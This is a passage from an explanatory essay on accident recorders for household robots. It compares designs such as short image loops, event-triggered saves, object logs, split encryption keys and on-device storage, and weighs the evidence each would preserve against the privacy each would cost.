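Neither outlet mentions a duty to keep records after an accident, although the standard is supposed to cover accountability. Such a duty may appear in one of the eight other mandatory standards that, as Mediafax's *China vrea să împiedice oamenii să se îndrăgostească de roboții umanoizi* reports, the ministry is also consulting on, including some on electrical and mechanical safety. Without such a duty, the rule on scrapping could destroy evidence, because an owner whose robot has badly injured someone may well want to get rid of it, and whoever scrapped it would have to wipe it. An exception for robots involved in a reported injury would prevent this. The draft would also give each robot a unique, tamper-proof identifier. If people could read it from the outside, it would help the pedestrian who fell over a robot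 find out who owns it.

### Designs that record less

Engineers can reduce the loss of privacy in several ways, but each makes some questions harder to answer. Suppose the robot in the litigator's example was clearing toys from the child's bedroom floor while her parents were in the kitchen.

The robot could keep only the last ten minutes of images, so a thief or a hacker would find ten minutes of family life instead of a year. If a sharp edge on its gripper cuts a child, investigators will have images of the accident only if someone switches the robot off soon afterwards. If the parents rush to hospital and leave it tidying, it will have recorded over those images by the time the family gets home. Even images that survive can't show how the gripper got the sharp edge if the damage happened when it hit a door frame that morning.

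*Saving only around an event.* The robot could permanently save those ten minutes when its sensors register a jolt, and delete everything else. But a gripper that slides across a cheek meets little resistance and may not trigger a save. Without a saved clip, investigators can't tell whether the robot touched the child or she fell against the bed. Relying entirely on the robot to detect an injury is unwise when the accident happened because it misread a movement. A "save" button that anyone in the room can press would help. The clip should stay in the sealed recorder rather than go to the phone of whoever pressed the button. Otherwise, any suspicious spouse would have the same tool as the husband in Taiwan.

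A robot can store descriptions of the objects it detects instead of images. A line such as "child, 0.6 metres, left" takes up almost no space and shows nobody undressed. But if the software mistook the child's hand for a toy, the record will contain only "toy", and investigators can't find out what was really in front of the gripper. The last entries in the log from the Tempe crash likewise described the woman as a bicycle. If a learned model controlled the arm, investigators also can't replay its decision with an edited image. Similarly, a robot that stores only the spoken commands it recognised keeps no record of a child who shouted "stop" too indistinctly for its software.

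Lists of objects can also expose private information. Engadget's summary of iRobot's privacy policy says that connected models may send room names, detected objects and the robot's movements. *So fresh so clean* (2024), a forensic study of the data that Roomba vacuums store online, warns that a leaked floor plan with furniture could reveal a user's habits. Someone who saw a cot or a wheelchair on a list of detected objects could infer that a baby or a wheelchair user lives there.

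*Dividing the key.* The robot could encrypt its images so that no single party can open them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. The robot draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, for example

y = 7 + 3x,

and gives away three points on it: (1, 10) to the household, (2, 13) to the manufacturer and (3, 16) to an independent body such as a regulator. It then destroys its own copy of the key. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the 7. One holder alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use enormous numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share gives away nothing.

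After the accident, the parents and the independent body could open the recording even if the manufacturer refused. The manufacturer and the independent body could also open it against the parents' wishes, which would matter if the injured child were a guest. The design keeps all the data but makes it hard to access. Investigators who want to know whether the arm had come close to the child in earlier weeks would have to ask for hours of bedroom video, and the independent body might reasonably refuse. If two of the holders lose their shares, nobody can open the recording. Adults in the household may also disagree, as the couple in Taiwan did, so someone has to decide which of them holds the household's share.

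*Keeping data on the robot.* Engadget recommends looking at Matic, whose vacuum processes its data on the robot and sends them through the cloud for remote use only with explicit consent. A fault like DJI's can't expose stored images that never reach a server, although a live video link would still be a risk. But the evidence then sits in the owner's home, where someone can reset the robot or throw it away. The manufacturer also can't find out whether its robots have reached towards children in other homes. It could instead collect a count, such as how often an arm had to stop within ten centimetres of a person. To reveal tampering, the robot only needs to send out the short hashes described earlier, which nobody can turn back into pictures.

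These designs work best in combination. A robot could keep a text log of its movements, decisions and software versions for a year, and delete encrypted images after ten minutes unless a jolt or a button press saves them. After the child's accident, investigators would have the images if someone had pressed the button in time. The text log might also show a jump in the gripper's motor current that morning, even though the picture of the door frame would be gone. Investigators would have no images of an accident that nobody noticed for hours, but that loss seems worth accepting in a bedroom.

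### Surveillance or protection?

Some people would reject even this much recording. An essay that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted argues that a robot's mere presence can interrupt solitude, as another person's would, and that the record of what people say to a social machine might "make a psychotherapist jealous". On this view, continuous recording at home is surveillance whatever its purpose. The cases above support this view, because a recording's intended purpose restricts only the people who accept it. A husband and a murder squad both used a vacuum cleaner's data for purposes unrelated to cleaning, and they would find uses for an accident recorder's data too.

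How much privacy people lose to a recorder also depends on how privacy is defined. *Privacy Sensitive Robotics* (2018) gives several definitions. Moore defines it as control over access to oneself and to information about oneself. A parent who holds a share of the key keeps some of that control, but a small child or a guest has none, and neither does someone like Rose, who depends on her care robot and can't easily send it away. Austin defines privacy as freedom from the "public gaze", including video surveillance in public, so passers-by have a claim to privacy too.

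The opposing argument starts from the fact that the robot needs its cameras anyway. In the litigator's example, the robot was continuously filming the bedroom and sending maps of the home to the manufacturer, so the family had already given up much of its privacy. If nobody had preserved the images of the accident, the robot would have filmed the child in her bedroom and she would still have had no evidence of how she was hurt. She would have been worse off than either a child whose robot never stored anything or one whose robot kept a protected record.

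This argument is strong for robots that already store or transmit what they film. It is weaker for a robot that uses each image for a fraction of a second and then discards it, because the recorder creates a new risk. The case for recording then depends on how badly the robot could hurt someone. A humanoid that lifts pans of boiling water near children can do enough damage to justify a ten-minute loop of encrypted images. A light vacuum cleaner usually can't, so a text log of its movements should be enough.
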